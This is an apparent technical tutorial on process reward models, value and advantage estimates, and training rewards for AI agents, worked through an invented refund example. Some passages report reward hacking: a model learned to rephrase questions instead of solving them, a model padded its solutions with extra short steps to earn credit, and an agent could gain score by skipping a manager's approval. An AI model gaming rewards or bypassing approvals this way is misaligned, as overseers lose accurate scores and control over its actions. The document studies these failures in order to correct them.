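The rules so far require an overseer to decide which earlier steps a later step relies on, and whether the agent has really dropped its mistake. An overseer who can rerun the agent can instead measure how likely it was to succeed just before and just after a step. A step that raised the chance of success gets a positive score and one that lowered it gets a negative score, whatever the step's premises were.

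### Value and advantage

The *value* of a point in a run is the probability that a given policy will succeed if it continues from there. With $\pi$ for the policy and $\tau_{\le t}$ for the run up to step $t$,

$$V^{\pi}(\tau_{\le t}) = \Pr(\text{success} \mid \tau_{\le t},\ \pi \text{ takes the remaining steps})$$

The *advantage* of a step is the change in value that it brings about:

$$A_t = V^{\pi}(\tau_{\le t}) - V^{\pi}(\tau_{\le t-1})$$

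The usual way to estimate value is the *Monte Carlo* method, which means repeated random sampling. The overseer restores the situation after step $t$, lets the agent finish the task $N$ times, and counts the successes, $K$. The estimate is $K/N$. The overseer repeats this for every other step.

The next table shows an example with invented values for the refund that ends with the right 60 euros. The value before step 1 is 0.80.

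| Step | Value after the step | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Opens the account | 0.82 | +0.02 |
| 2. Opens order 4471 | 0.40 | −0.42 |
| 3. Checks the policy for 40 euros | 0.35 | −0.05 |
| 4. Looks up the refund method | 0.35 | 0 |
| 5. Drafts a 40-euro refund | 0.25 | −0.10 |
| 6. Notices the mismatch and opens order 4417 | 0.82 | +0.57 |
| 7. Refunds 60 euros | 1.00 | +0.18 |

Opening the right order at step 6 brings the value back to 0.82, its level before the mistake. A step can score zero and still be useful. The lookup at step 4 scores zero even though the agent needs the information, because the agent would almost certainly have looked it up later anyway, and doing it now doesn't change its chances.

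The draft's score of −0.10 is based on the assumption that an agent with a finished draft tends to submit it. If agents usually spot the toaster once they see it in a draft, the score would be positive. Continuing the run repeatedly from before and after the draft would show which is true.

In the version where the agent submits 40 euros, the first five scores are unchanged because the record up to that point is the same. The submission then lowers the value from 0.25 to zero, so it scores −0.25. The biggest drop is at step 2, which is also the decisive error. If the agent instead opens the right order and types 600 euros, the biggest drop is at step 7, which is again the decisive error.

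An overseer could use the value itself as the score, but that gives low scores to steps taken from a bad position. The refund-method lookup would get 0.35 here, and perhaps 0.85 in a run where the agent had the right order open. Opening order 4417 would get 0.82, the same as opening the account, although only opening the order rescued a failing run.

It isn't always clear which kind of score a judge produces. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that some researchers use "PRM" for a model that estimates value, while others use it for one that estimates whether a step is correct.

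When the environment is unpredictable, a simple before-and-after comparison also picks up luck. Suppose the payment system crashes just after the agent opens the right order. The value falls, but the agent did nothing wrong. The standard definition avoids this by averaging over everything the environment might have returned:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

Here $s$ is the situation before the step, $a$ is the action, and $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the chance of success after taking $a$, averaged over the possible responses. If each action has only one possible response, the two formulas give the same result.

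### Why the change is a better score than the level

*Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) argues for scoring steps in mathematical solutions by advantage. In one example, a search extends several partial solutions at once but can keep only the best few. One candidate step lowers the chance of success by 0.05, and another, in a different partial solution, raises it by 0.20. If those solutions started at 0.60 and 0.30, their values after the steps would be 0.55 and 0.50. A search that ranks by value would keep the harmful step and might drop the helpful one.

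Setlur and colleagues rank candidates by the value plus a multiple of the advantage. They include the value because a good step in a hopeless solution may not be worth pursuing. In their tests with a 9-billion-parameter model, this search was eight times as compute-efficient as a search by value alone.

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) uses a small example to show that rewarding value can also lead an agent to the wrong plan. The agent first picks route B or route C, then makes a second choice, which earns either 1 or 0 on route B and either 2/3 or 1/2 on route C. The best plan is to take route B and earn 1.

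Now suppose the values come from a poor policy that takes route B and always makes the worse second choice. Under that policy, route B is worth 0 and route C is worth 1/2. The table adds up the scores for an agent that makes the better second choice on either route:

| Route | Value, first + second choice | Advantage, first + second choice | What the agent really earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 |
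| C | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 | 2/3 |

An agent that maximises total value takes route C and loses 1/3, while one that maximises total advantage takes route B. The advantages have to be summed, because an agent that looked only at the advantage of the first choice would also take route C.

The advantages along a run add up to the final result minus the starting value, and the starting value is the same for every route. In the refund example, the seven advantages add up to 0.20, which is 1.00 minus 0.80. Ranking runs by total advantage is therefore the same as ranking them by result, and an agent can't raise its total by making an error and repairing it. Total value, by contrast, counts route C's high early values in addition to its final result. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie prove that accurate estimates of any policy's advantages, even a poor policy's, lead to the same best plan as the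 real rewards.

### Who should finish the runs?

Value, like the decisive error, depends on which policy continues the run from each point. Setlur and colleagues call this policy the *prover* and recommend using a different policy from the one developers want to improve.

One reason, which applies only to training, is that standard reinforcement learning from final results already reinforces each step according to the agent's own advantages, so adding them as an extra reward doesn't change the update. The other is that advantages measured under some policies don't separate good steps from bad ones. A weak prover fails from nearly every point and a very strong one succeeds from nearly every point, so the advantages are close to zero in both cases.

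Training a solver on a strong prover's values can make it worse. If the solver only restates the question, a strong prover will still solve the problem, so the restatement gets a high value. When Setlur and colleagues trained a model on such values, it learned to rephrase the question and never solved it.

They adjust the prover's strength by giving the original policy $K$ attempts and keeping the best one. If a single attempt succeeds with probability $v$, and the overseer can always recognise a success, the prover succeeds with probability

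$$1 - (1-v)^K$$

A step's effect on the chance of success depends on how hard the task is. The next table compares opening the wrong order in the refund with an invented step that helps on a hard problem.

| Step | One attempt | Best of 4 | Best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful step on a hard problem, 0.02 to 0.10 | +0.08 | +0.27 | +0.49 |
| Opening order 4471, 0.82 to 0.40 | −0.42 | −0.13 | 0.00 |

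Extra attempts make the helpful step easier to identify on the hard problem, but they hide the mistake on the refund, because an agent with 32 tries will almost certainly recover from it.

In Setlur and colleagues' searches with their smallest model, a prover that kept the best of four attempts worked better than one that kept the best of two or of 32. For their largest, 27-billion-parameter model, a 9-billion-parameter prover worked better than the large model itself. Overall, their search was more than 8% more accurate than having an outcome judge pick among finished solutions. Training with the prover's advantages as an additional reward made the model more than 7% more accurate than training with an outcome judge alone.

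This advice is for improving a model, but an overseer may instead want to explain one agent's failure. To measure how opening order 4471 changed that agent's chances, the overseer should have the same agent finish the runs. Using a stronger prover would show that the mistake was recoverable, which is useful to know but doesn't explain why the agent failed to recover.

### Noise, self-correction and cost

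A few continuations give only a rough estimate. With eight from each point, the standard error of the difference between 0.40 and 0.35 is about 0.24, so the change of −0.05 at the policy check could not be distinguished from random variation. Reducing the standard error to 0.025 would take about 750 continuations from each point. Even the drop of 0.42 at step 2 is only about two standard errors with eight continuations.

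Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, train a PRM to report how uncertain its estimate is. The PRM predicts a chance of success $\mu$ and a concentration $\kappa$, and its uncertainty is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\kappa+1}}$$

An estimate of 0.40 has an uncertainty of 0.22 if $\kappa$ is 4, but only 0.07 if $\kappa$ is 50. The PRM learns to assign a high probability to the observed count, for example 6 successes out of 16, instead of treating 6/16 as the exact answer. Li, Huang and colleagues used this PRM to choose among 16 solutions to each problem, marking down solutions with many uncertain steps. Accuracy was 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points higher on average than with an ordinary PRM, depending on the underlying model.

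Many projects simplify the counts further and call a step correct if any continuation succeeds. This is a poor rule for an agent that can correct itself. After the refund agent mistakenly opens order 4471, it still has a 40% chance of success, so at least one of eight continuations will succeed about 98% of the time, and the rule will label the mistake correct. Even the draft for the toaster would be labeled correct about 90% of the time.

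Yang and colleagues, whose rules for error propagation and cessation give credit for recovery directly, raise this objection to Monte Carlo labels for long, self-correcting solutions. They also tested how much the labels depend on the model that finishes the solutions. Two models of similar size, fine-tuned on the same data, labelled the steps of 1,000 solutions, and their labels matched on only 79% of steps. Agreement fell as the solutions got longer.

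Some of that disagreement is legitimate, since two models can have different chances of success from the same point. Some is probably random, because one lucky continuation can change a label. Either way, an overseer should record which model produced the labels.

The labels also take a lot of computing time to produce. Yang and colleagues ran eight continuations from each of nearly a million steps, which took about 23,040 hours of processor time on A100 graphics processors, or roughly 83 seconds per step.

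They then trained one PRM on these Monte Carlo labels and another on labels that a language model gave to the same solutions under their own rules. When choosing among 64 solutions to each competition problem, the Monte Carlo PRM picked a correct one for 76.0% of problems and the other PRM for 78.6%. When a different model wrote the solutions, the figures were 43.6% and 51.8%. This is decent evidence against the simplified labels, at least for solutions with a lot of self-correction. It is weaker evidence about advantages, because labels that require only one success don't record the drop from 0.82 to 0.40.

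### Estimates for agents that can't start again

Finishing an agent's run many times may be impossible as well as expensive. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent can't go back and try again after an irreversible action. An overseer can avoid this problem with a simulated copy of the shop, but building one takes work, and the copy may behave differently from the real one.

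Running the continuations is slow even in simulation. *ProAct* (2026) measured 3 to 6 seconds per step for a fairly small model. At that speed, running eight continuations from every point in a 20-step run would take roughly an hour and a half to three hours if they ran one after another. *ProAct* therefore uses a policy that acts at random to finish the runs. That may work where random actions sometimes earn a reward, but random clicking would almost never complete a refund, so every estimated chance of success would be close to zero.

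In *AgentPRM*, Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025) avoid most of the continuations by training a judge on the difference between its own estimates at neighbouring steps. If the judge's estimate is 0.40 at one step and 0.80 at the next, and the run then succeeds, training raises the earlier estimate. They argue that an agent's actions often can't be clearly classed as correct or incorrect. For example, a browsing agent that clicks the wrong button can go back, and an agent that wants to comment on a page has to leave it to log in first.

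One judge learns both the value of each step and the change in value from the step before. In a search that kept eight candidates at a time, it raised success on a simulated shopping site to 76.0%, compared with 54.5% for a judge that learned only the value. On simpler navigation tasks the two judges were nearly equal, at 89.8% and 89.1%.

Another way to run fewer continuations is to reuse runs the overseer already has. In *Back to the Definition*, Yao, Fu and colleagues (2026) take several runs of the same task and merge the points where different runs reached the same situation. This produces a graph in which each node is a situation and each action leads from one node to another. A program gives finished runs a value of 1 or 0, then works backwards, setting each node's value to the average of the values that followed it.

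Suppose eight agents handle the refund. Five open order 4417. Four of them refund 60 euros, and one types 600. The other three open order 4471. One of these notices the mistake, opens order 4417 and refunds 60 euros, while the other two submit 40 euros.

- **Right order open:** six runs pass through this point and five succeed, so the value is 5/6, or 0.83.
- **Wrong order open:** one run in three moves on to the right order, so the value is 1/3 × 5/6, or 0.28.
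- **Account open:** five of the eight runs succeed, so the value is 0.63.

Opening the right order therefore scores about +0.21, opening the wrong one −0.35, and correcting the mistake +0.56. These figures omit the small discount that Yao and colleagues apply to later rewards. The agent that typed 600 euros still gets credit for opening the right order, and the agent that recovered still loses points for opening the wrong one. Scoring eight separate runs of seven steps would otherwise have needed more than 300 extra continuations.

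The method depends on recognising when two situations are the same. Yao and colleagues merge points whose descriptions match exactly or, for free text, are similar enough. Matching by similarity is risky here because a text-matching program could rate the pages for orders 4417 and 4471 as nearly identical. Merging can also hide what an agent did earlier. An agent that opens order 4417 after already paying out 40 euros for the toaster isn't in the same situation as one that went there directly.

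Yao and colleagues tested the scores by training small agents on them. The better of their two main comparisons is with a method that gives every step the score of its whole run. On simulated household tasks, agents succeeded 97.4% of the time with the graph-based scores and 72.8% with the whole-run scores. But most of that gain depends on a further adjustment, which rescales the advantages of different actions taken from the same node. A simplified version of their method reached 96.1% with the adjustment and 71.3% without it. On the shopping site, the unadjusted scores still beat the whole-run scores, with success rates of 72.9% and 56.8%.

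Oh and colleagues need no continuations or parallel runs at all. They compare the probability that a trained model gives to an action with the probability that the same model gave it before reinforcement learning:

$$A(s,a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{trained}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{before}}(a \mid s)}$$

This type of training rewards success but also penalises the model for departing from its earlier behaviour, with $\beta$ setting the size of the penalty. The model should therefore change its behaviour only where doing so improves its results. Oh and colleagues prove that the formula exactly equals the advantage for a perfectly trained model. If training had cut the probability of opening order 4471 from 0.10 to 0.02, the logarithm for that action would be −1.61. If training had raised the probability of opening order 4417 from 0.90 to 0.98, the logarithm would be +0.09.

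Real training is never perfect, and Oh and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders can rarely check how close a public model's training came. The score also reflects the rewards used in training, which may not match what the shop considers a good refund. In their tests, choosing the best of eight runs by this score gave an average success rate of 62.1% with one model, compared with 54.7% for choosing at random. But on two of the four benchmarks, this method did no better than a single run in which the model always took its most probable option.

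### When the final check misses the harm

All of these estimates depend on what counts as success. Suppose again that refunds above 50 euros need a manager's approval, and that managers sometimes refuse or forget to answer. If success only means that the customer received 60 euros, skipping the approval might raise the chance of success from 0.82 to 0.95, so the unauthorised step would score +0.13. Asking the customer to confirm the item could get a negative score, because some customers never reply.

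Setlur and colleagues accept that a solver may need trivial or even incorrect steps to reach an answer. That is reasonable for mathematics, but a high advantage doesn't excuse an agent's unauthorised payment.

An overseer can reduce the problem by counting a run as failed if the agent breaks a rule. Skipping the approval would then reduce the chance of success to zero. But this only covers harms that somebody thought to include. A check for missing approvals wouldn't catch the agent emailing a refund confirmation to the wrong customer.

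## Scoring and comparing whole runs

An overseer sometimes needs one score for a whole run, for example to pick the best of eight attempts at a task or to choose between two agents. The usual method is to combine the step scores. The result depends on the labelling rule and on how the scores are combined.

### The refund under four rules

The table applies the four rules to the refund that ends with the right 60 euros. The third column uses Fan and colleagues' rule, the fourth uses conditional correctness, and the last repeats the invented changes in the chance of success.

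| Step | Wrong after the first error | Wrong until recovery | Judged on its own premises | Change in chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Opens the account | + | + | + | +0.02 |
| 2. Opens order 4471 | − | − | − | −0.42 |
| 3. Checks the policy for 40 euros | − | − | + | −0.05 |
| 4. Looks up the refund method | − | + | + | 0 |
| 5. Drafts a 40-euro refund | − | − | + | −0.10 |
| 6. Opens order 4417 | − | + | + | +0.57 |
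| 7. Refunds 60 euros | − | + | + | +0.18 |
| Whole run | 1 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 6 of 7 | +0.20 |

The same run is therefore 14%, 57% or 86% correct depending on the scoring rule, so a share of correct steps means little unless the overseer also says which rule was used.

The rules also differ in how well they separate this run from the one in which the agent submits 40 euros at step 6:

| Rule | Refunds 60 euros | Refunds 40 euros |
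|---|---|---|
| Wrong after the first error | 14% | 17% |
| Wrong until recovery | 57% | 33% |
| Judged on its own premises | 86% | 83% |
| Sum of changes in the chance of success | +0.20 | −0.80 |

Under the first rule, the failed run scores higher because it is one step shorter. Judging each step on its own premises gives the runs nearly equal scores. The sums differ by exactly 1, which is the difference between success and failure.

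### Product, minimum, mean and last step

A PRM usually gives each step a score between 0 and 1 instead of a plus or a minus. For a run of $T$ steps with scores $p_1, \dots, p_T$, the common ways of combining them are

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t \qquad\quad \min_t \, p_t \qquad\quad \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t \qquad\quad p_T$$

Lightman and colleagues use the product, which they interpret as the probability that every step is correct.

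Suppose a judge trained on Fan and colleagues' rule scores the steps of the 60-euro refund 0.95, 0.10, 0.20, 0.90, 0.15, 0.90 and 0.95. A second agent opens the account, opens the right order and looks up the refund method. It then truthfully tells the customer that refunds take up to five days, and stops without submitting one. None of its steps is false, so the judge scores them 0.95, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.50.

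| Method | Error, recovery, 60 euros paid | No false step, nothing paid | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.002 | 0.41 | The failure |
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.50 | The failure |
| Mean | 0.59 | 0.83 | The failure |
| Last step | 0.95 | 0.50 | The success |

The agent that never paid the customer ranks highest under three of the four methods. Its failure is an omission, so no single step gets a very low score for it.

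Under the product and the minimum, a recovery can't make up for an error. Once step 2 has scored 0.10, neither result can rise above 0.10. The minimum also doesn't depend on how many errors there were. Every error lowers the product, and so do the steps that depend on it. The policy check and the draft therefore cut the score by a further factor of about 33, although the agent misread only one number.

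Jia and colleagues' method treats a solution as correct only if every step is. In an appendix, they acknowledge that this fails when a later step can correct an earlier one, and they suggest viewing a solution as a graph that each step can extend, modify or prune. An overseer could adapt this idea by multiplying only the scores of steps that the final result still relies on. For the refund, those are steps 1, 4, 6 and 7, and the product is 0.73. But like a condensed solution, this score leaves out any wrong payment made along the way.

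The mean does allow for recovery, but padding inflates it, as it does the share of valid steps. Adding up the scores is worse, because every extra step with a positive score helps. *SeekJudge* (2026), a reward system for agents that operate computers, averages its step scores for this reason. *SCI-PRM* (2026), which scores scientific reasoning with tools, keeps the sum but subtracts a fixed penalty $\lambda$ for each step:

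$$S(\tau) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t - \lambda T$$

With a penalty of $\lambda$ per step, an extra step raises a run's total score only if the step scores above $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, a pointless lookup that scores 0.90 would still add 0.40 to the total.

Fan and colleagues found some evidence for averaging. They had five judges choose among eight attempts at each research question, either by the number of positive steps or by the share of steps that were positive. Choosing by share worked better with all five judges, but only by two to four questions out of 53.

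The product has the opposite bias, against longer runs. A flawless run of 20 steps that each score 0.97 gets 0.54, while a five-step run with one doubtful step at 0.65 and the rest at 0.97 gets 0.58. Lightman and colleagues acknowledge a slight bias of this kind. Taking the $T$-th root of the product gives the geometric mean, which removes the bias and scores the flawless run at 0.97. *Grounding the Score* (2026) compared five ways of combining scores for reasoning about images and found the geometric mean best or close to best. But the geometric mean doesn't solve the problem of recovery, since the 60-euro refund gets 0.42 and the agent that paid nothing gets 0.80.

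Scoring a run by its last step alone ignores the earlier steps. Suppose the agent submits a 40-euro refund for the toaster, then opens the kettle's order and refunds 60 euros. The last step is right, but the shop has paid out 100 euros. *AdaRubric* (2026), a method for grading agents against criteria written for each task, uses a mean that can give later steps more weight. It recommends the minimum step score for safety-critical tasks in which any failed step disqualifies the run. The minimum works only if the step scores reflect severity. If opening the wrong order and paying the wrong refund both score 0.10, the minimum can't distinguish a harmless mistake from a costly one.

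Judges may also be less reliable near the end of a run. *LUCID* (2026) compared a GPT-5-mini judge's verdicts with the true labels. When steps in the last fifth of a solution restated earlier material, the judge accepted too few of them, by 43.9 percentage points. A run that ends with a summary could therefore lose to one that doesn't, especially if only the last step counts.

### What the step scores measure

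*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) explains that the right way to combine scores depends on what they estimate. If each score is the chance that one step is correct, multiplying the scores or taking the lowest is reasonable. If each score is the chance of eventual success from that point, the last one already takes the whole run into account, and multiplying them counts the same chance of success repeatedly.

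Multiplying the seven invented values for the 60-euro refund, for example, gives 0.008, although the run has succeeded.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues tested this by having PRMs pick the best of eight solutions. The last score worked significantly better than the product or the minimum for PRMs trained on Monte Carlo estimates. But it worked worse for PRMs trained on verdicts from humans or a language model. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) had found much the same pattern.

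Labels that allow for recovery are an exception. Yang and colleagues train their PRM on the correctness of individual steps but rank solutions by the last score. This makes sense for solutions that correct themselves, because a low score for a repaired mistake shouldn't determine the whole solution's rank.

Scoring a run by its lowest step score can also unintentionally become a check of the final answer. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues found that four of the public PRMs they examined gave the lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions. That step usually contains the answer, so in those cases the minimum gives little information about the earlier reasoning.

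For written solutions, the choice of how to combine step scores often makes little difference. Lightman and colleagues' judge picked a correct solution for 78.2% of problems with the product and 77.6% with the minimum. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, using the last score or the product gave average results within about one point of each other for each solver model listed. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) found that the mean did slightly better than the minimum but kept the minimum, on the grounds that one error invalidates a proof.

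That reasoning doesn't apply to agents that can undo their mistakes. Oh and colleagues tried 25 combinations of methods for merging scores within a step and across steps, using four sets of agent tasks. The best combination depended on the tasks and the model, so developers should test combinations on runs from the agent they want to score.

### Agents that stop early

Comparing agents by their share of correct steps can also favour an agent that gives up early. Of the five agents whose runs Fan and colleagues labelled, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 succeeded least often but had a relatively high share of correct steps. On difficult tasks it tended to give up before it could make many wrong steps.

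A refund agent that opens the account and then gives up would score 100%. If it opened the wrong order before giving up, it would score 50%, still more than the 33% for the agent that carried on and paid 40 euros. Agents that persist often accumulate errors. On GAIA, a set of research questions, failed runs averaged 7.8 steps and successful runs averaged 4.0.

The share of correct steps also depends on the tasks. In failed runs, 64.3% of steps were correct on BFCL, which tests the use of software functions, compared with 25.5% on HotpotQA, which asks questions that need several lookups. An agent's average could therefore rise just because its tests included more tasks like BFCL's.

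Fan and colleagues recommend *first-error accuracy* for a fairer comparison:

$$\text{first-error accuracy} = \frac{\text{runs where the judge and the humans agree on the first error}}{\text{all runs}}$$

Each run counts once, however long it is. By contrast, *step accuracy*, the share of all steps that the judge labels as the humans did, gives long runs more weight. The best of 20 judges, Gemini 3 Flash with extended reasoning, reached 81.6% on step accuracy but 65.8% on first-error accuracy. Fan and colleagues suggest that later wrong steps are easier to spot than the mistake that caused them.

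First-error accuracy is lower on long runs because the first error is harder to find. On the longest quarter of the runs it fell by 11 to 22 points, while step accuracy fell by 4 to 13. First-error accuracy can also be misleadingly high for a lenient judge. If neither the judge nor the humans mark any step as −1, the run counts as a match, so a judge that never marks a step as −1 gets every error-free run right.

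Both measures grade the judge, so they make comparisons between judges fairer but don't correct the inflated share of an agent that stops early. To account for that, the overseer has to report the success rate next to the share.

The number of steps alone is not a reliable way to compare runs. *Towards a Systematic Study of Embodied System 2* (2026) does not treat fewer steps as better, because an agent may take few steps by failing early. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026), a test of web agents, the smaller agents each succeeded on 34% to 37% of tasks. Of these, Fara took the fewest steps but also gathered the least information of any agent tested, which suggests it explored too little.

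A more reliable option is to base the overseer's count on what the task requires. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) divides each web task into checkpoints, each with its own list of checks. Its strictest score requires every check to pass, and its loosest is the share of checks that pass. For the refund, the checks might be that the agent identified the right order, paid the right amount and left other orders alone. An agent can't add checks by padding its run, and if it gives up, it fails the checks it never reached.

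### What to report

A single number will always hide something about a run with errors. Five facts cover most of what an overseer needs, in addition to whether the task succeeded:

| | Recovers and refunds 60 euros | Refunds 40 euros | Refunds 40, then 60 | Stops without paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First error | Step 2 of 7 | Step 2 of 6 | Step 2 of 8 | No wrong step, but the refund is missing |
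| Independent errors | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 omission |
| Dependent steps | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Recovered? | Yes, at step 6 | No | Partly, the first payment stands | No |
| Lasting harm | None | Customer is owed 20 euros, toaster's record is wrong | Shop has lost 40 euros, toaster's record is wrong | Customer is still waiting |

A report should give the step number of the first error alongside the total number of steps in the run. *Grounding the Score* tried dividing the first number by the second, with 1.0 for a run without errors. But if steps count from 1, an agent that did everything right until it typed 600 euros in the last step would also score 1.0.

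Dependent steps get their own line because they aren't new mistakes, and lasting harm gets one because good steps elsewhere shouldn't offset it.

Each run should count at most once in each rate, however many tool calls it contains. *From Evidence to Action* (2026), which studies how tool-using agents fail, counts runs this way. The recovery rate should also be reported with the error rate. Suppose one agent errs in 10 of 100 runs and recovers in four, while another errs in 50 of 100 and recovers in 40. The second has twice the recovery rate, 80% against 40%, but it leaves errors unrepaired in ten runs, compared with six for the first. An agent that never errs has no recovery rate, so the overseer should report the rate as unavailable instead of as zero.

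If the overseer has to choose a single run, it is better to apply the criteria in order than to average them. The overseer first discards runs with serious lasting harm, then keeps those that seem to have succeeded, and uses the step labels to choose among those. Fan and colleagues tested the last two stages on their 53 research questions. Adding step labels to a judge's verdict on the outcome improved the choice with all five judges, by one to eight questions.

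## Turning the labels into training rewards

Developers can also use an overseer's scores to train the agent, which makes steps with positive scores more likely and steps with negative scores less likely. A labelling rule that does no harm in a report can therefore reinforce bad behaviour when its scores are used as rewards.

### Scores from the final result alone

Yang, Jiang and colleagues name *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO) as one of the two dominant training methods. The agent attempts the same task several times, and run $i$ earns a reward $R_i$ of 1 for success or 0 for failure. Every step of that run then gets the same score:

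$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}$$

Papers call this number an advantage because it serves as a crude estimate of the change in value.

Five of the eight refund agents in the earlier example succeed. Three of the eight open order 4471 by mistake, and only one of those three recovers. Each step in a successful run scores +0.77, and each step in a failed run scores −1.29.

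An action's total score across the runs is more informative than its score in any single run. All eight agents open the customer's account, so the scores for that step cancel out. Opening order 4471 totals −1.81 over three runs, and going straight to order 4417 totals +1.81 over five, so the agent learns to prefer the right order without any step labels. But checking the policy for a 40-euro refund also totals −1.81, even though the agents did it properly, because it happens in the same three runs as opening order 4471. If all eight agents had failed, every score would be zero and the agent would learn nothing.

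### Rewarding or sparing the steps before the first error

A first-error label separates the correct steps at the start of a failed run from the rest. *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,000 failed mathematics solutions and found that 88% began with at least one correct step. On average, 34% of the steps came before the first error.

Some of these openings were worth keeping. On 8 of 30 competition problems, the model failed all 32 times but later reached the right answer by continuing from one of its own correct openings. (This is partly because it had more tries, since it continued each opening another 32 times.)

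Their method, Verifiable Prefix Policy Optimization (VPPO), uses a PRM only to find the first error in a failed run. Each step then earns a credit:

$$c_{i,t} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if run } i \text{ succeeds} \\ \alpha & \text{if run } i \text{ fails and step } t \text{ is in the rewarded prefix} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Liu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5. They average the credits within each run, then across the group, and subtract the result from every credit.

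Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff*, have a general-purpose language model find the first error, at position $p_i$. They start from the two GRPO scores, $A_{\text{cor}}$ for successful runs and $A_{\text{inc}}$ for failed ones, and set

$$A_{i,t} = \begin{cases} A_{\text{cor}} - b & \text{if run } i \text{ succeeds} \\ \lambda A_{\text{cor}} - b & \text{if run } i \text{ fails and } t < p_i \\ A_{\text{inc}} - b & \text{if run } i \text{ fails and } t \ge p_i \end{cases}$$

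The offset $b$ makes the scores average zero over the group. Han and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0, which mostly avoids penalizing the correct prefix but does not reward it.

The table shows the results of these formulas for the eight refunds. All steps count as equally long, and the agents that go straight to the right order are assumed to take five steps.

| Step | Final result only | Liu and colleagues | Han and colleagues |
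|---|---|---|---|
| Any step in a run that pays 60 euros | +0.77 | +0.30 | +0.62 |
| Failed run, before the first error | −1.29 | −0.20 | −0.15 |
| Failed run, first error and everything after it | −1.29 | −0.70 | −1.44 |

The columns use different scales, so values can be compared only within a column. Under both methods, opening the account now has a positive total because the failed runs no longer cancel out the successful ones.

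The prefix score is still slightly negative here because most of the runs succeed. Liu and colleagues got better results by raising negative prefix scores to zero for a model that already followed instructions well, but by leaving them unchanged for two less developed models.

Han and colleagues justify their cut-off by arguing that anything follows from a falsehood. This argument has the weaknesses described earlier, and they acknowledge that it isn't a proof. The method needs only the location of the first error.

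Judges find that location more easily when they have a correct solution. Han and colleagues tested three judges on 50 correct and 50 incorrect mathematics solutions. Except in the last column, the percentages below are for judges that had a correct reference solution.

| Judge | Right verdict on the solution | Within one sentence of the human's first error | Average distance in sentences | Right verdict when given a wrong reference |
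|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed frontier model | 92 | 80 | 1.2 | 81 |
| Qwen3-32B | 91 | 57 | 3.3 | 60 |
| Gemma3-27B | 93 | 52 | 3.8 | 51 |

In training, the judge therefore solves each problem first. If its answer is wrong, the problem falls back to ordinary GRPO.

Both methods did better than training on final results alone. The next table gives average accuracy in per cent, with a range where Han and colleagues used three different judges.

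| Method, model and task | Final result only | With first-error scores |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, Qwen3-4B-Base, mathematics | 34.0 | 35.4 |
| Liu and colleagues, Qwen3-8B-Base, mathematics | 37.0 | 38.0 |
| Liu and colleagues, Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 43.3 | 44.8 |
| Han and colleagues, Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 61.7 | 63.7–65.7 |
| Han and colleagues, Qwen3-4B, coding | 24.2 | 25.6–26.0 |
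| Han and colleagues, Phi-4-mini, mathematics | 49.8 | 50.9–51.7 |
| Han and colleagues, Phi-4-mini, coding | 21.7 | 23.3–24.9 |

The baseline in the first three rows is GRPO without the division by the standard deviation, because VPPO also omits that step. The gains over ordinary GRPO are slightly larger, at 1.4 to 1.9 points.

In mathematics, most of the benefit in *Cliff* came from locating the error. When the judges gave only one verdict per solution, the Qwen model scored 61.2% to 62.4%, about the same as with no judge. In coding, the location mattered less. Phi-4-mini scored 24.9% with the frontier judge whether or not the judge located the error.

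An agent's task often has no answer key, so developers can't always check the judge's own solution. Without that check, math accuracy fell by less than a point with the frontier judge but by 1.4 to 2.6 points with the other two. Phi-4-mini then did no better than with ordinary GRPO, and it did worse with Gemma as the judge.

In theory the gains on hard tasks could be much larger. Liu and colleagues analyse a task of $H$ two-way choices with only one right path. When the agent learns only from final results, the number of attempts it needs grows roughly as $2^H/H$, because it learns nothing until it happens to make every choice correctly. With prefix rewards, the number grows roughly in proportion to $H$. The proof assumes a judge that always locates the error correctly and a task in which no wrong choice can be corrected, which is true of few agent tasks.

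### Extra steps and longer text

Rewarding everything before the first error also rewards the model for writing more text there. The PRM in VPPO scores the steps as the model marks them ("Step 1", "Step 2" and so on). The model learned to split long steps into many short ones, so that most of the text still earned credit when part of it was wrong. On one algebra problem, a model trained this way took 26 steps to reach an answer that a model trained with Liu and colleagues' corrected reward reached in four.

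Their fix is to stop rewarding the prefix shortly before the error. They exclude as many tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) from its end as the question contains. Most of the extra little steps fall in this unrewarded part. With this change, the number of steps dropped substantially, and the 4-billion-parameter base model's average accuracy rose from 34.4% to 35.4%. The number of excluded tokens has no deeper justification, but the alternatives did slightly worse. Excluding a fixed 200 tokens gave 34.9%, and excluding a tenth of the solution's length gave 34.5%.

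The prefix reward also has to be well below the reward for success. Accuracy was nearly the same with $\alpha$ at 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, but at 0.9 it fell to 33.0%, lower than when only final results were rewarded.

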